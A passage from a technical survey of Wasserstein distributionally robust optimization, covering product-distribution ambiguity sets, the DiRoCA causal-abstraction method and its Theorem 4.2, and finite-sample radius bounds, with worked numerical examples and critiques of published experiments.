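The same idea works for a finite set of outcomes. Suppose an analyst tosses ten independent coins together 1,000 times. Each joint toss has 1,024 possible results. Applying Weissman's inequality directly to the joint distribution, with k = 1024 and δ = 0.05, gives an L1 radius of 1.19, while the largest possible L1 distance is 2.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a much better result because it adds up over products. The probability that a product distribution gives to an outcome is the product of the component probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio of two such probabilities is a sum over components. Averaging gives

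KL(Q, P) = KL(Q_1, P_1) + … + KL(Q_K, P_K).

For a single coin, the Chernoff bound states that the share of heads reaches a given value above its true probability, or falls to a given value below it, with probability at most exp(−N·KL), where KL is the divergence of that share from the truth. Adding the two sides,

Pr( KL(P̂_k, P_k) ≥ η ) ≤ 2 exp(−Nη).

The calculation then takes three steps.

1. Setting the right side equal to δ_k = 0.00512 gives η = ln(2/0.00512)/1000 = 0.0060 for each coin.
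2. Adding the ten terms gives KL(P̂⊗, P) ≤ 0.060 with probability at least 0.95.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 distance is then at most √(2 × 0.060), or 0.35.

Adding the components' KL terms and taking the square root at the end makes the error grow like √K, whereas adding their L1 radii makes it grow like K. Adding the radii is valid because the L1 distance between two product distributions is at most the sum of the L1 distances between their components. Hoeffding's inequality gives each coin an L1 radius of 0.109, so the total for ten coins is 1.09, hardly better than the radius for the joint table.

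The joint table is a poor centre even for fair coins. In a typical sample of 1,000, about 38% of the 1,024 outcomes do not occur. Each outcome has an expected count just below 1, so the table gives too much probability to every outcome that does occur. Its L1 distance from the true distribution is then exactly twice the true probability of the missing outcomes, or 0.75 on average. The product of the ten estimated coins is only about 0.08 away on average, because it gives positive probability to combinations that the analyst has not seen.

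Here too, bounding the total directly gives a smaller radius than adding the separate limits. N times each coin's KL exceeds x with probability at most 2e^(−x), so the sum over ten coins is no larger, in distribution, than 10 ln 2 plus the sum of ten independent exponential variables with mean 1. The 95th percentile of that sum of exponentials is 15.7. Adding 10 ln 2 and dividing by N gives a total KL radius of 0.023, which corresponds to an L1 radius of 0.21.

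### The price of N^K points

The main drawback of the method is the amount of computation it needs. In an example from Chaouach and colleagues, with five components and 100 observations, the product centre has 10^10 points. Their optimisation problems need several variables and constraints for every point, so they cannot use this centre directly.

Storing the K columns instead of the full list of points solves the storage problem, but the computation can still be hard. *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard* (2022) proves that computing an optimal transport cost from a product distribution is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a hard search problem. This is true even when the product distribution is uniform on K binary digits and the target has only two points.

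If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one component, its worst expected value over the hyperrectangle is the sum of K separate worst cases. Each uses only the N values in one column, so the analyst handles NK values instead of N^K. *Structured ambiguity sets* proves that the separate worst cases multiply when the loss is a product of such terms and all of them are nonnegative. For example, the probability that every machine in a group fails is the expected value of such a product.

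When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one component, its expectation depends only on the marginals. The bound therefore holds even if the components are dependent, provided the analyst splits δ across them and applies a union bound. Independence matters for losses that involve interactions between components.

These losses raise another difficulty because the hyperrectangle is not convex, meaning that it does not contain every mixture of its members. For example, two coins that always land heads have a product distribution, and so do two coins that always land tails, but an equal mixture of these distributions gives the pair of glued coins, which is not a product. Maximising an expected loss over a nonconvex set can produce several local maxima, and the usual duality results do not apply.

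### A convex set with several transport limits

The multi-transport hyperrectangle of *Structured ambiguity sets* restores convexity by dropping the requirement that its members be product distributions. A distribution Q belongs to it if a single transport plan from P̂⊗ to Q has an average transport cost of at most ε_k^p in each component k. The set contains the Wasserstein hyperrectangle, because the product of the optimal component plans meets all K limits. It therefore contains P with at least the same probability. The only product distributions in it are those already in the Wasserstein hyperrectangle.

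The extra distributions can raise the worst-case expected loss. For example, suppose the centre is the distribution of two independent fair coins, with tails coded as 0, and each coin has a W_1 radius of 0.1. The loss is 1 if both coins land tails and 0 otherwise, so its expected value under the centre is 0.25.

- In the Wasserstein hyperrectangle, each coin can have a probability of tails of at most 0.6, and the worst expected loss is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
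- In the multi-transport hyperrectangle, the adversary can move a mass of 0.1 from heads–tails to tails–tails and another 0.1 from tails–heads. The worst expected loss is 0.45.

The second distribution has the same marginals as the first, but its coins are dependent. An ordinary W_1 ball of radius 0.2 around the same centre also gives 0.45. For this loss, the multi-transport set benefits from the product centre, but the set's separate limits add no further benefit.

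In exchange, the worst case has a dual that holds for every upper semicontinuous loss ℓ with a finite expected value under the centre. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss never jumps upwards as the outcome moves away from a point. For a fixed decision, the worst expected loss equals

inf over λ_1, …, λ_K ≥ 0 of [ Σ λ_k ε_k^p + average over ζ of sup over ξ of ( ℓ(ξ) − Σ λ_k ρ_k(ζ_k, ξ_k)^p ) ],

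where the sums run over the K components and ζ runs over the N^K points of the centre. The number λ_k acts as a price for moving mass in component k. For each ζ, the inner supremum finds the outcome with the highest loss after subtracting the transport charges. The first sum adds back the value of the permitted transport. The dual for an ordinary ball has the same form but only one price.

Every choice of nonnegative prices gives a valid upper bound, even if it is not the best one. For W_1, suppose the loss has slope at most L_k in component k. Setting λ_k = L_k makes moving away from ζ unprofitable, so the inner supremum is ℓ(ζ). The worst expected loss is then at most

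E_P̂⊗[ℓ] + L_1ε_1 + … + L_Kε_K.

To compute a bound without listing the N^K points, the analyst draws one value at random from each column, computes the loss, and repeats. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss over a million draws falls below E_P̂⊗[ℓ] by less than 0.002 times the range of the loss, except with probability 0.001. The analyst adds 0.002 times the range to the bound and 0.001 to δ.

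For decisions that require the exact worst case, Chaouach and colleagues turn the dual into standard optimisation problems. If p = 1 and the loss is the largest of several linear functions, the result is a convex program with finitely many constraints. If p = 2 and the loss is quadratic, the result is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can also handle. They extend the method to constraints that must hold with a stated probability. *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization* concludes that the multi-transport version gives tractable problems for a much wider range of losses, with an acceptable increase in conservatism.

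### Reducing the number of points

Chaouach and colleagues also shrink these programs by clustering the centre. One option is to replace each column's N values with a few representative points and take the product of the clustered columns. The set keeps its coverage, by the triangle inequality, if the analyst increases ε_k by the W_p distance between the original column and the clustered one. With five components and ten representative points each, the centre has 100,000 points instead of 10^10.

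The analyst can instead cluster the points of the product centre directly and choose how many points remain in total. Each ε_k must then increase by the distance that the clustering moves mass in component k. Lloyd's algorithm, a standard clustering method, gives these distances because it assigns each point to a cluster, but the analyst must first process the large set of points.

Clustering works best when K is small, because the volume limit also applies to the clustered centre. In the ten-coordinate example, any centre with 1,000 points is at least 1.03 from the uniform distribution, even if it summarises 10^30 others, so the enlarged radii must add up to at least 1.03 to cover that distribution. With a million points, the minimum is still 0.52. An analyst with ten components and a loss that does not separate may therefore do better with the slope bound and random draws.

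### The two numerical examples

*Structured ambiguity sets* tests the multi-transport hyperrectangle by placing a recharging station for two drones. The drones' positions are independent, and each drone has a 10% chance of being in the area where it can recharge. The loss is the sum of the squared distances from the station to the drones, counted only when both are in that area. The simulation uses 50 observations of the pair and compares a hyperrectangle with a W_2 radius of 0.01 for each drone to an ordinary ball of radius 0.014 over 30 runs. The station was within 0.3 of its best location in 60% of runs with the hyperrectangle and 13% with the ball.

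Most of the difference probably comes from the product centre. Both drones are in the recharging area with probability 0.01, so about 61% of samples of 50 contain no such observation. The product centre has 2,500 points, and on average about 25 of them put both drones in the area. In 99% of samples, at least one point does. The example is therefore especially favourable to recombining data.

It doesn't test coverage, however, because the radii do not come from a concentration inequality. Outside the recharging area, each drone's position is uniform over a rectangle of 20 by 22 units. By the volume argument, any distribution supported on 50 points is more than 1.1 away from a drone's true distribution in W_2. That is over a hundred times the chosen radius, so neither ambiguity set contained the true distribution in any run.

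In the 2025 paper's example, a power company must buy enough electricity to cover demand after using a random supply of renewable power. Demand and renewable supply are independent in the simulation, and the company has 20 observations of each. Chaouach and colleagues choose the smallest radius for which, with 90% confidence, the purchase keeps the average shortfall in the worst 20% of cases within a set limit.

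| Ambiguity set | Points in the centre | Smallest sufficient radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary W_1 ball | 20 | 0.6 |
| Multi-transport hyperrectangle | 400 | 0.4612 |
| The same with clustered columns | 72 | 0.4637 |

For the two hyperrectangles, the radius is that of the smallest enclosing ball. Clustering to 9 values for supply and 8 for demand left the radius almost unchanged. Both hyperrectangles led to smaller purchases on average than the ordinary ball.

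These radii are also not coverage radii. Chaouach and colleagues found them by simulating many samples from the known true distribution, which a real company could not do. Renewable supply is between 11 and 16 with probability 0.4 and between 24 and 27 otherwise. If the share of low values in the sample is wrong, the excess mass must move at least 8 units. A W_1 ball of radius 0.6 can therefore contain the true distribution only if 7, 8 or 9 of the 20 values are low, which happens in 51% of samples. The ordinary ball and the unclustered hyperrectangle thus contain the true distribution at most about half the time, although the purchase meets its limit 90% of the time.

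Weather affects both electricity demand and renewable supply, so a real company would have to check the independence assumption before using either hyperrectangle. If the components are dependent, the Wasserstein hyperrectangle excludes the true distribution at every sample size.

The doctoral thesis *Exploiting structure in distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, 2026) extends the approach to controlling linear systems with unknown disturbances. The controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead, and the thesis moves all the distributionally robust computation offline, before the controller starts to run.

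## Certifying a learned map over the ambiguity set

Coverage limits how far the true distribution can lie from the data. An analyst who fits a map to the data also needs to know how large the map's error can be under the true distribution. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) studies this problem for maps between two models of the same system. For example, a detailed model might track smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, while a coarse model tracks only smoking and cancer. Each model is a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives every variable as a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise term. A model's environment is the joint distribution of its noise terms.

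An abstraction map turns states of the detailed model into states of the coarse one. If the abstraction is perfect, the mapped states have the same distribution as the coarse model's states, with or without interventions. To measure how far a map is from perfect, the analyst first recovers a noise sample for each model by subtracting from each variable the value that its equation predicts. Each noise sample is the centre of a W_2 ball. A certificate for the map is an upper bound on its error that holds for every pair of environments, one from each ball.

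### A bound from the triangle inequality

When the equations are linear, the detailed model's variables equal LU, where U is the vector of its noise terms and L is the forward matrix, whose entries give the total effect of each noise term on each variable. For example, if X = U_X and Y = 2X + U_Y, then Y = 2U_X + U_Y, and the rows of L are (1, 0) and (2, 1). The coarse model's variables equal HV, with noise V and forward matrix H. A linear abstraction map is a matrix T, and its mismatch is the W_2 distance between the distributions of TLU and HV.

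Let ‖A‖ be the spectral norm of a matrix A, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. Suppose the detailed model's ball has radius ε_ℓ, the coarse model's ball has radius ε_h, and each ball contains its model's true environment. The certificate follows in three steps.

1. Take the best transport plan between the sampled and true noise of the detailed model, and apply TL to both ends of every move. The result is a transport plan between the two distributions of TLU, and no move has become longer by a factor of more than ‖TL‖. These distributions are therefore at most ‖TL‖ε_ℓ apart.
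2. By the same argument, the sampled and true distributions of HV are at most ‖H‖ε_h apart.
3. Go from the true distribution of TLU to the sampled one, across to the sampled distribution of HV, and from there to the true one. By the triangle inequality,

true mismatch ≤ mismatch on the data + ‖TL‖ε_ℓ + ‖H‖ε_h.

If the mismatch on the data is 0.50, ‖TL‖ = 1.2, ‖H‖ = 1 and both radii are 0.11, the certificate is

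0.50 + 0.132 + 0.11 = 0.742.

The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit of 0.50 − 0.242 = 0.258, so if coverage holds, sampling error alone cannot account for all of this map's mismatch.

The bound cannot be improved without more information. Suppose each model has one noise term and the mapped samples lie 0.50 above the coarse ones. If the true noise is 0.11 higher than the sample in the detailed model and 0.11 lower in the coarse one, the true mismatch is exactly 0.742.

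### Fitting and certifying on the same data

Coverage bounds the mismatch of every T at once, just as it bounds every loss function, so the analyst can fit and certify T on the same data. By the union bound, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ_ℓ − δ_h, where δ_ℓ and δ_h are the failure probabilities of the two balls.

When coverage holds, the bound also holds for every intervention. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and cuts them off from their usual causes. This changes L and H and adds constants to the equations. The constants affect the mismatch on the data but not the two stretching terms. An analyst who knows the equations can therefore run the sampled noise through the altered equations to certify T for an intervention that nobody has carried out.

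The certificate also gives a criterion for choosing T. Suppose a second map has a smaller mismatch of 0.45 on the data but ‖TL‖ = 2. Its certificate is 0.45 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.78, so the first map has the better guarantee. Minimising the certificate means fitting the data with a penalty on ‖TL‖, weighted by the radius.

For nonlinear equations, the same argument works if ‖TL‖ is replaced by the steepest slope of the whole function from noise to mapped state. The analyst must be able to bound that slope. Felekis and colleagues mention random forests as a way to estimate nonlinear equations, but a random forest produces a function with jumps, so this argument gives no finite certificate for it.

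### Training against shifted samples

Felekis and colleagues do not minimise this certificate. Their method, DiRoCA (Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions), searches for a damaging shift of the sampled noise and fits T against it. Let Θ_ℓ and Θ_h be matrices with one column for each of the N samples, giving the shift of that sample's noise. The budget for each matrix is

‖Θ‖_F ≤ ε√N,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as saying that the mean squared shift is at most ε². With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.11, the budget is 11, which is enough to move every point by 0.11 or a single point by 11.

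For an intervention ι, let Z_ι be the matrix whose columns are the differences between each mapped detailed sample and the coarse sample paired with it. The general version of DiRoCA solves

minimise over T: max over Θ_ℓ, Θ_h of the average over ι of ‖Z_ι + TΘ_ℓ − Θ_h‖_F².

It alternates between two kinds of gradient step.

1. Hold the shifts fixed and change T in the direction that reduces the average squared error. The experiments use five such steps per round.
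2. Hold T fixed and change the shifts in the direction that increases the error. The experiments use two such steps per round. If a shift matrix exceeds its budget, scale it back to the limit.
3. Stop when the objective changes by less than 0.0001 between rounds.

For each fixed shift, the objective is convex in T, so its maximum over shifts is also convex in T. Finding the worst shift is harder because it requires maximising a convex function, and gradient steps can stop before reaching the largest value. The method then trains T against a shift that is less damaging than the worst case.

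For linear models with Gaussian noise, a second version shifts means and variances instead of individual samples, using the closed-form expression for W_2 between Gaussians. Part of that expression is hard to differentiate, so the search for the worst case maximizes a simpler lower bound on the error.

The Frobenius objective depends on how the rows of the two samples are paired. Felekis and colleagues argue in their appendix that paired rows describe the same underlying unit, but they also assume that the two environments are independent, which would make the pairing arbitrary. Suppose each model is a single standard normal noise term and T is a number t. The two distributions are identical when t = 1, but with independent rows the average squared difference is t² + 1, which is smallest at t = 0. Felekis and colleagues prove that the paired error is never smaller than the squared W_2 distance,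 so a certificate that uses the paired error is valid but may be very loose. At t = 1, the square root of the paired error is about 1.41, although W_2 is close to zero in a large sample. An analyst can get a tighter certificate by computing the W_2 mismatch for the finished map.

### Theorem 4.2 and its proof

Write r_ℓ = ε_ℓ√N and r_h = ε_h√N for the two budgets. Theorem 4.2 of Felekis and colleagues states that, for every T, the worst-case value of the DiRoCA objective is at most

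the average over ι of ( ‖Z_ι‖_F + r_ℓ‖T‖ + r_h )².

The proof is short.

1. DiRoCA uses the same shifts for all interventions. Allowing a different worst shift for each one can only increase the error, so the maximum of the average is at most the average of the separate maxima.
2. For one intervention, the triangle inequality gives ‖Z_ι + TΘ_ℓ − Θ_h‖_F ≤ ‖Z_ι‖_F + ‖TΘ_ℓ‖_F + ‖Θ_h‖_F.
3. T stretches each column of Θ_ℓ by a factor of at most ‖T‖, so ‖TΘ_ℓ‖_F ≤ r_ℓ‖T‖. The last term is at most r_h.
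4. Squaring and averaging over the interventions gives the bound.

A lemma in the appendix states that the bound for a single intervention equals the maximum, but its proof shows only that the bound is an upper bound. Suppose there is one sample with Z = (0, 1), and T keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with zero. With r_ℓ = 1 and r_h = 0, the largest possible squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, while the lemma gives (1 + 1)² = 4. The theorem needs only the upper bound, so it is still correct.

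The theorem holds for any map T, so the analyst can compute the bound for whatever map the alternating steps produce, even if it isn't the best one.

### Whether the theorem covers the true environment

For a single intervention, dividing the bound by N and taking the square root gives

‖Z_ι‖_F/√N + ε_ℓ‖T‖ + ε_h.

This has the same form as the certificate, except that ‖T‖ replaces ‖TL‖ and the factor ‖H‖ is missing. It may not bound the error in the true environment, for two reasons.

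Shifting N samples produces only distributions with N equally weighted points. The W_2 ball also contains continuous distributions, so the main text is wrong to say, citing the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, that any distribution in the ball can take this form. The appendix more accurately describes the step as restricting attention to shifted samples. Theorem 4.2 alone therefore doesn't cover a continuous true environment, even when the ball contains it. This gap is easy to close for linear models, because the certificate derivation at the start of this section works for every distribution in the ball.

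The missing L and H are more serious. The general version splits each variable into the value its equation predicts and a noise term. It computes the predicted values once and does not update them when the noise shifts. But if the noise in X shifts, X shifts too, and so should every variable X affects. According to one passage in the appendix, shifted noise passes through the equations, but the objective and the printed algorithm both keep the predicted values fixed.

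In the model Y = 2X + U_Y, if T selects Y, then ‖T‖ = 1 but ‖TL‖ = ‖(2, 1)‖ ≈ 2.24. If the mismatch on the data is zero, the coarse environment is known exactly and ε_ℓ = 0.11, the formula from Theorem 4.2 gives a bound of 0.11. But if the true noise is shifted from the sample by 0.11 in the direction (2, 1), Y shifts by 0.246, so the mismatch is more than twice the bound even though the true environment is inside the ball.

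The version of DiRoCA for linear models does pass the shifts through L and H. The proof of Theorem 4.2 then uses ‖TL‖ and ‖H‖ for each intervention, and the resulting bound covers the true environment whenever the two balls cover it. Keeping the predicted values fixed is also harmless when an intervention sets all the causes of the variables that remain free. The interventions in the battery data described below meet this condition, because the experimenters set the only variable that has any effects.

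### The experiments

Felekis and colleagues test DiRoCA on five data sets, three of them simulated. In Simple Lung Cancer, the abstraction removes tar from a chain of three variables. In linear LUCAS, it reduces six variables from a lung cancer simulation to three, and in nonlinear LUCAS it does the same with nonlinear equations in the detailed model. The battery data come from two experiments in which a gap setting in the production process affects the amount of material deposited. One experiment recorded that amount at two places, and the other recorded it as a single number. Coloured MNIST contains colour images of handwritten digits, and T must map the 3,072 pixel values of each image to 64 numbers produced by a trained encoder. Felekis and colleagues had to estimate the equations for the battery and image data.

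The most informative comparison is with the same training procedure at radius zero. The barycentre method, adapted from a method in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2024), averages over the interventions and then fits T. The two variants of Abs-LiNGAM, by Riccardo Massidda and co-authors, use least squares on data collected without interventions.

In the main test, the experimenters add random noise to the held-out data of both models. They describe this as contaminating a fraction α of the samples, after Huber's model. Their formula, however, is

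(1 − α)X + α(X + noise) = X + α·noise,

which adds noise to every sample and uses α to set its size. The table gives results for α = 1. In other tests, they match some interventions in the detailed model with the wrong ones in the coarse model. Errors are squared and their scales differ between data sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The prescribed radii are those that Felekis and colleagues present as coming from a concentration inequality for W_2. The figures after ± are standard deviations, and each pair of radii gives the detailed model first.

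| Test | Radius zero | Prescribed radii | Best radii | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, added noise | 320 ± 148 | 297 ± 168 at (0.55, 0.41) | 268 ± 142 at (1, 1) | 357 ± 145 |
| Coloured MNIST, added noise | 22,201 ± 1,493 | 215 ± 9 at (61.69, 0) | 48 ± 1 at (20, 0) | 471 ± 9 |
| Linear LUCAS, added noise | 1,291 ± 2 | 2,928 ± 3 at (0.10, 0.03) | 982 ± 18 at (4, 4) | 1,879 ± 2 |
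| Linear LUCAS, wrong interventions | 305.5 ± 1.3 | 459.1 ± 2.8 at (0.11, 0.11) | 304.1 ± 7.8 at (4, 4) | 359.5 ± 1.4 |
| Nonlinear LUCAS, wrong interventions | 18.7 ± 0.9 | 18.2 ± 0.9 at (0.47, 0.45) | 9.1 ± 0.3 at (4, 4) | 21.4 ± 1.0 |

For the fourth row, the main text gives prescribed radii of (0.11, 0.11), while the appendix lists the same result with (0.10, 0.03).

The largest gain is on coloured MNIST, but a relative error of 215% is still poor. If the measure is what its label suggests, always predicting zero would give an error of 100%. In the rotation test, the experimenters correct the average prediction before measuring the error, so predicting the same values for every image would give at most 100%. The prescribed radius does worse than that too, with errors of 102% for images rotated by 30 degrees and 106% for 90 degrees. At radius 20, the errors are 28% and 31%.

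On the battery data, the advantage over radius zero is 23, much smaller than either standard deviation. Radii of (0.5, 0.5), nearly identical to the prescribed pair, give an error of 268, which is 29 lower than the prescribed pair gives. Such a small change in the radii should have little effect on the best map, so differences of this size may reflect the training procedure more than the radius.

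### Why the prescribed radius did worse on linear LUCAS

With the wrong interventions, linear LUCAS has an error of 459 at the prescribed radii and 305.5 at radius zero. The pattern is the same on clean data, where the error is 310 at radius zero, 470 at the prescribed radii, 333 at (1, 1) and 311 at (4, 4). If robustness alone raised the error, a radius of 0.1 would raise it less than a radius of 1. The pattern suggests that training stopped at a poor map.

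The size of the learned maps supports the same conclusion. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every variable raises the expected squared error per sample by σ²(‖T‖_F² + h), where h is the number of coarse variables, so the increase in error from the clean to the noisy data gives a rough measure of ‖T‖_F². On linear LUCAS, this measure is about three times as large at the prescribed radii as at radius zero, whereas a penalty on large maps should have made it smaller.

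Doubling the radii from (4, 4) to (8, 8) changes almost nothing in any of the simulated data sets. An exact worst-case shift uses the full radius, so a larger radius should normally lead to a different map. The gradient steps probably stopped before they reached the edge of the ball. A result reported at radius 4 or 8 may therefore come from a less damaging shift than the ball allows.

The formula for the effect of added noise also explains why DiRoCA does well at larger radii. The term σ²h is the same for every method, so heavy noise favours methods that learn a small T. Training against shifts penalises large maps, much as ridge regression penalises large coefficients. At (4, 4) on linear LUCAS, the squared size of T is a little over half its value at radius zero, and the error on clean data is almost unchanged. This result is useful, but it would make sense even if the balls had no stated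 probability of containing the true environment.

The nonlinear LUCAS results are further evidence that the shifts act as regularisation. On the noise samples used in training, the error is 2.4 when training at radius zero and 13.5 when training at (4, 4). On fresh noise, the error at (4, 4) falls to 9.0, while the error at radius zero rises to 16.4 because training had fitted the particular noise values in the sample.

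### What the radii in the experiments mean

Felekis and colleagues describe the best radius as the one that performs best in each setting, and they do not mention a separate validation set for choosing it. For the simulated data, they tried radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Choosing the radius with the lowest test error brings back the optimiser's curse, so the reported error is likely to be somewhat too low. The large gain on coloured MNIST is unlikely to come from this selection alone, but the small gains on the battery data and in linear LUCAS with the wrong interventions could. An analyst tuning the radius should choose it on one part of the data and measure the error on another.

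The best radius is larger than the prescribed one on the battery data and in both LUCAS simulations, but only about a third as large on coloured MNIST. The prescribed radii are a poor test of the concentration theory because Felekis and colleagues chose the constants in the formula by hand. With the constants they report, the formula cannot give a radius above about 3.1 for any sample size, so it cannot by itself explain the 61.69 prescribed for coloured MNIST. That radius is also larger than one that can be set without data. Pixel values lie between −1 and 1, so a ball of radius 55.4 around a uniformly grey image contains every possible distribution of images.

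The lay summary of *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* on the ICML website says that the method trains against worst-case but realistic changes. In the linear LUCAS test, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in each variable and moves a typical sample of the six detailed variables by about 24 units, far more than a radius of 0.11 or even 4 is meant to allow for. A coverage radius accounts only for sampling error, so an analyst who expects the environment to change also needs to add an allowance for the shift. On coloured MNIST, the noise moves each image by about 28 units, which is less than the prescribed radius but more than the best one.

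None of the result tables compares an error with the bound from Theorem 4.2, so the experiments do not show how tight the bound is or how often it holds. The linear simulations could test both because their noise distributions are known. One could draw many samples, fit a map to each, compute its certificate with ‖TL‖ and ‖H‖, and compare that certificate with the mismatch under the true noise. If the radii are valid, the mismatch should exceed the certificate in at most a fraction δ of the samples.

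## When a smaller radius is enough

A certificate can hold even when the ball misses the true distribution, so an analyst who knows which losses a task involves can often use a radius too small for coverage. The gain is little or nothing with a single bounded variable, but it can be large in ten dimensions.

### Every loss or only a few

By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, a W_1 ball of radius ε contains P exactly when every function with slope at most 1 has a true expected value at most ε above its sample average. Most tasks involve only a few of these functions.

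Suppose each observation ξ is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and each loss has the form w·ξ, where the weight vector w has Euclidean length 1. Each loss has slope 1, so its worst-case expectation over the ball exceeds the sample average by exactly ε, provided the ball may include distributions outside the cube. Let μ be the true mean of ξ and μ̂ the sample mean. The true expected loss exceeds the sample average by w·(μ − μ̂), which is at most ‖μ − μ̂‖. The certificates for all these losses therefore hold whenever ε ≥ ‖μ − μ̂‖. For N = 1000 and δ = 0.05, three steps give a sufficient radius.

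1. Each coordinate has a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected value of ‖μ − μ̂‖² is at most 10/(4N). The expected value of ‖μ − μ̂‖ is at most the square root of this, or 0.05.
2. Replacing one observation moves μ̂ by at most √10/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, ‖μ − μ̂‖ exceeds its expected value by more than √10 × 0.0387 = 0.122 with probability at most 0.05.
3. The radius is 0.05 + 0.122 = 0.172.

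Covering the true distribution requires a much larger radius. A Euclidean ball of radius r in ten dimensions has volume 2.55r^10, so by the volume argument any 1,000 points are at a W_1 distance of at least 0.41 from the uniform distribution on the cube. If the data are uniform, the ambiguity ball of radius 0.172 therefore never contains the true distribution, yet its certificates for these linear losses all hold in at least 95% of samples. Reducing the W_1 distance to 0.172 would take at least 6.5 million observations.

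The difference comes from functions such as the distance from ξ to the nearest sample point. This function has slope 1 and a sample average of zero, but its expected value under the uniform distribution is at least 0.41. A linear loss cannot dip at each sample point like this, so its sample average is much closer to its expected value.

When ξ is a single number between 0 and 1, coverage does not require a larger radius than the two losses ξ and −ξ do. Hoeffding's inequality for those losses and the DKW inequality for coverage both give a radius of 0.043.

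### Covering the best parameter

When the goal is to estimate a parameter, a weaker condition on the ball is enough. Let θ* be the parameter with the lowest expected loss under P. Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, require only that the ball contain some distribution, not necessarily P, under which θ* has the lowest expected loss. Their method finds the radius in three steps.

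1. For each parameter θ, define the profile distance as the smallest W_2 distance from P̂ to a distribution under which θ is optimal. Because the loss is convex in θ, being optimal means that the derivative of the loss with respect to θ averages to zero.
2. As N grows, N times the squared profile distance of θ* settles to a fixed limiting distribution. The analyst can estimate this distribution by simulation from the data.
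3. Let c be its 95th percentile. The radius is ε = √(c/N).

In the large-sample limit, the set of parameters that are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball is a 95% confidence region for θ*. This set contains both the robust estimate and the ordinary estimate from the sample.

For example, the loss ‖ξ − θ‖² is smallest on average when θ is the mean. Shifting every point by the same amount is the smallest change that gives the sample a different mean, so the profile distance of the true mean is ‖μ − μ̂‖, the quantity that determined the radius for linear losses. For uniform data on the ten-dimensional cube, c is 1.53 and the radius for N = 1000 is 0.039. This is less than a quarter of 0.172 because it is based on the actual variance of the data and a large-sample approximation, whereas 0.172 is valid at N = 1000 for every distribution on the cube.

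The theorem assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and convex in θ, that θ* is unique, and that certain second moments are finite. Blanchet and colleagues also show why N^(−1/2) is the natural rate for the radius. If the radius shrinks faster, the robust estimate has the same limiting distribution as the ordinary one, so the robustness has no effect in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the robust estimate generally approaches θ* only as fast as the radius shrinks. A coverage radius of order N^(−1/10) would therefore slow the estimate's convergence. In two places their introduction gives the squared radius as c/√N, but their theorem requires c/N.

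The analyst gives up the bound on expected loss and any guarantee for finite N. Suppose the data fall into two clusters separated by a gap, and the loss includes a large constant for every outcome in the upper cluster. The constant does not depend on θ, so it does not affect the profile distance. Within a W_2 ball of radius √(c/N), only a fraction of the mass of order 1/N can cross the gap, but the upper cluster's share of the sample differs from its true probability by an amount of order 1/√N. If the constant is large enough, the certificate is too low in nearly half of all large samples, although the confidence region for θ* is still valid.

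### Bounding the loss for every parameter

In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rui Gao proves bounds on the expected loss itself. The bounds hold for every N and simultaneously for all parameters in a chosen family. For W_1, the argument has three steps.

1. Suppose P satisfies the transport–entropy inequality for W_1 with constant C. For one loss with slope at most L, the true expected loss is more than L√(Ct/N) above the sample average with probability at most exp(−t).
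2. Choose M parameters so that every parameter in the family lies within 1/N of one of them. A union bound extends the first step to all M if t + ln M replaces t.
3. Moving from any parameter to the nearest of these M changes the loss by an amount of order 1/N. This adds a residual term to the bound.

With probability at least 1 − 1/N − exp(−t), the true expected loss for every parameter is then at most the residual plus the worst case over a W_1 ball of radius

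ε = √( C(t + ln M)/N ).

If the loss has k parameters, ln M is of order k ln N. The radius therefore depends on the number of parameters instead of the data's dimension, and it shrinks as N^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, for any fixed k. The result also requires every loss to approach its steepest slope far from the data, as a linear loss does. Otherwise the worst case over the ball could exceed the sample average by less than ε times that slope.

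For the unit-weight linear losses, C = D²/2 = 5 and ln M is about 76 at N = 1000. The radius is then 0.63, with a residual of about 0.01. Gao also derives a sharper bound using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses in a family can match random signs attached to the observations. This bound gives a radius of 0.43, with a similar residual.

| Euclidean W_1 radius for ten numbers in [0, 1], δ = 0.05 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
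|---|---|---|
| Linear losses, from the error of the sample mean | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Linear losses, Gao's bound with M parameters | 0.63 | 0.079 |
| Linear losses, Gao's bound with Rademacher complexity | 0.43 | 0.044 |
| Coverage of the uniform distribution, at least | 0.41 | 0.26 |

At N = 1000, neither of Gao's radii is below the minimum radius for coverage, so the better rate does not help yet. At N = 100,000, both are far below it. The direct calculation gives smaller radii because it relies on the losses being linear, whereas Gao's theorems also apply to many nonlinear losses.

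The analyst still needs to know C from outside the data, and the certificate must include the residual. For W_2, Gao's theorem requires losses with smooth gradients and a distribution that satisfies the stronger W_2 version of the transport–entropy inequality. This inequality rules out data with a gap, such as the gap that caused the certificate to fail in the two-cluster example.

### Exact bounds without a residual

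Azizian and colleagues remove the residual. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case expected loss over a W_2 ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every loss in the family at once. The radius must be at least of order √((1 + ln(1/δ))/N) and at most slightly less than half a critical radius that does not depend on N.

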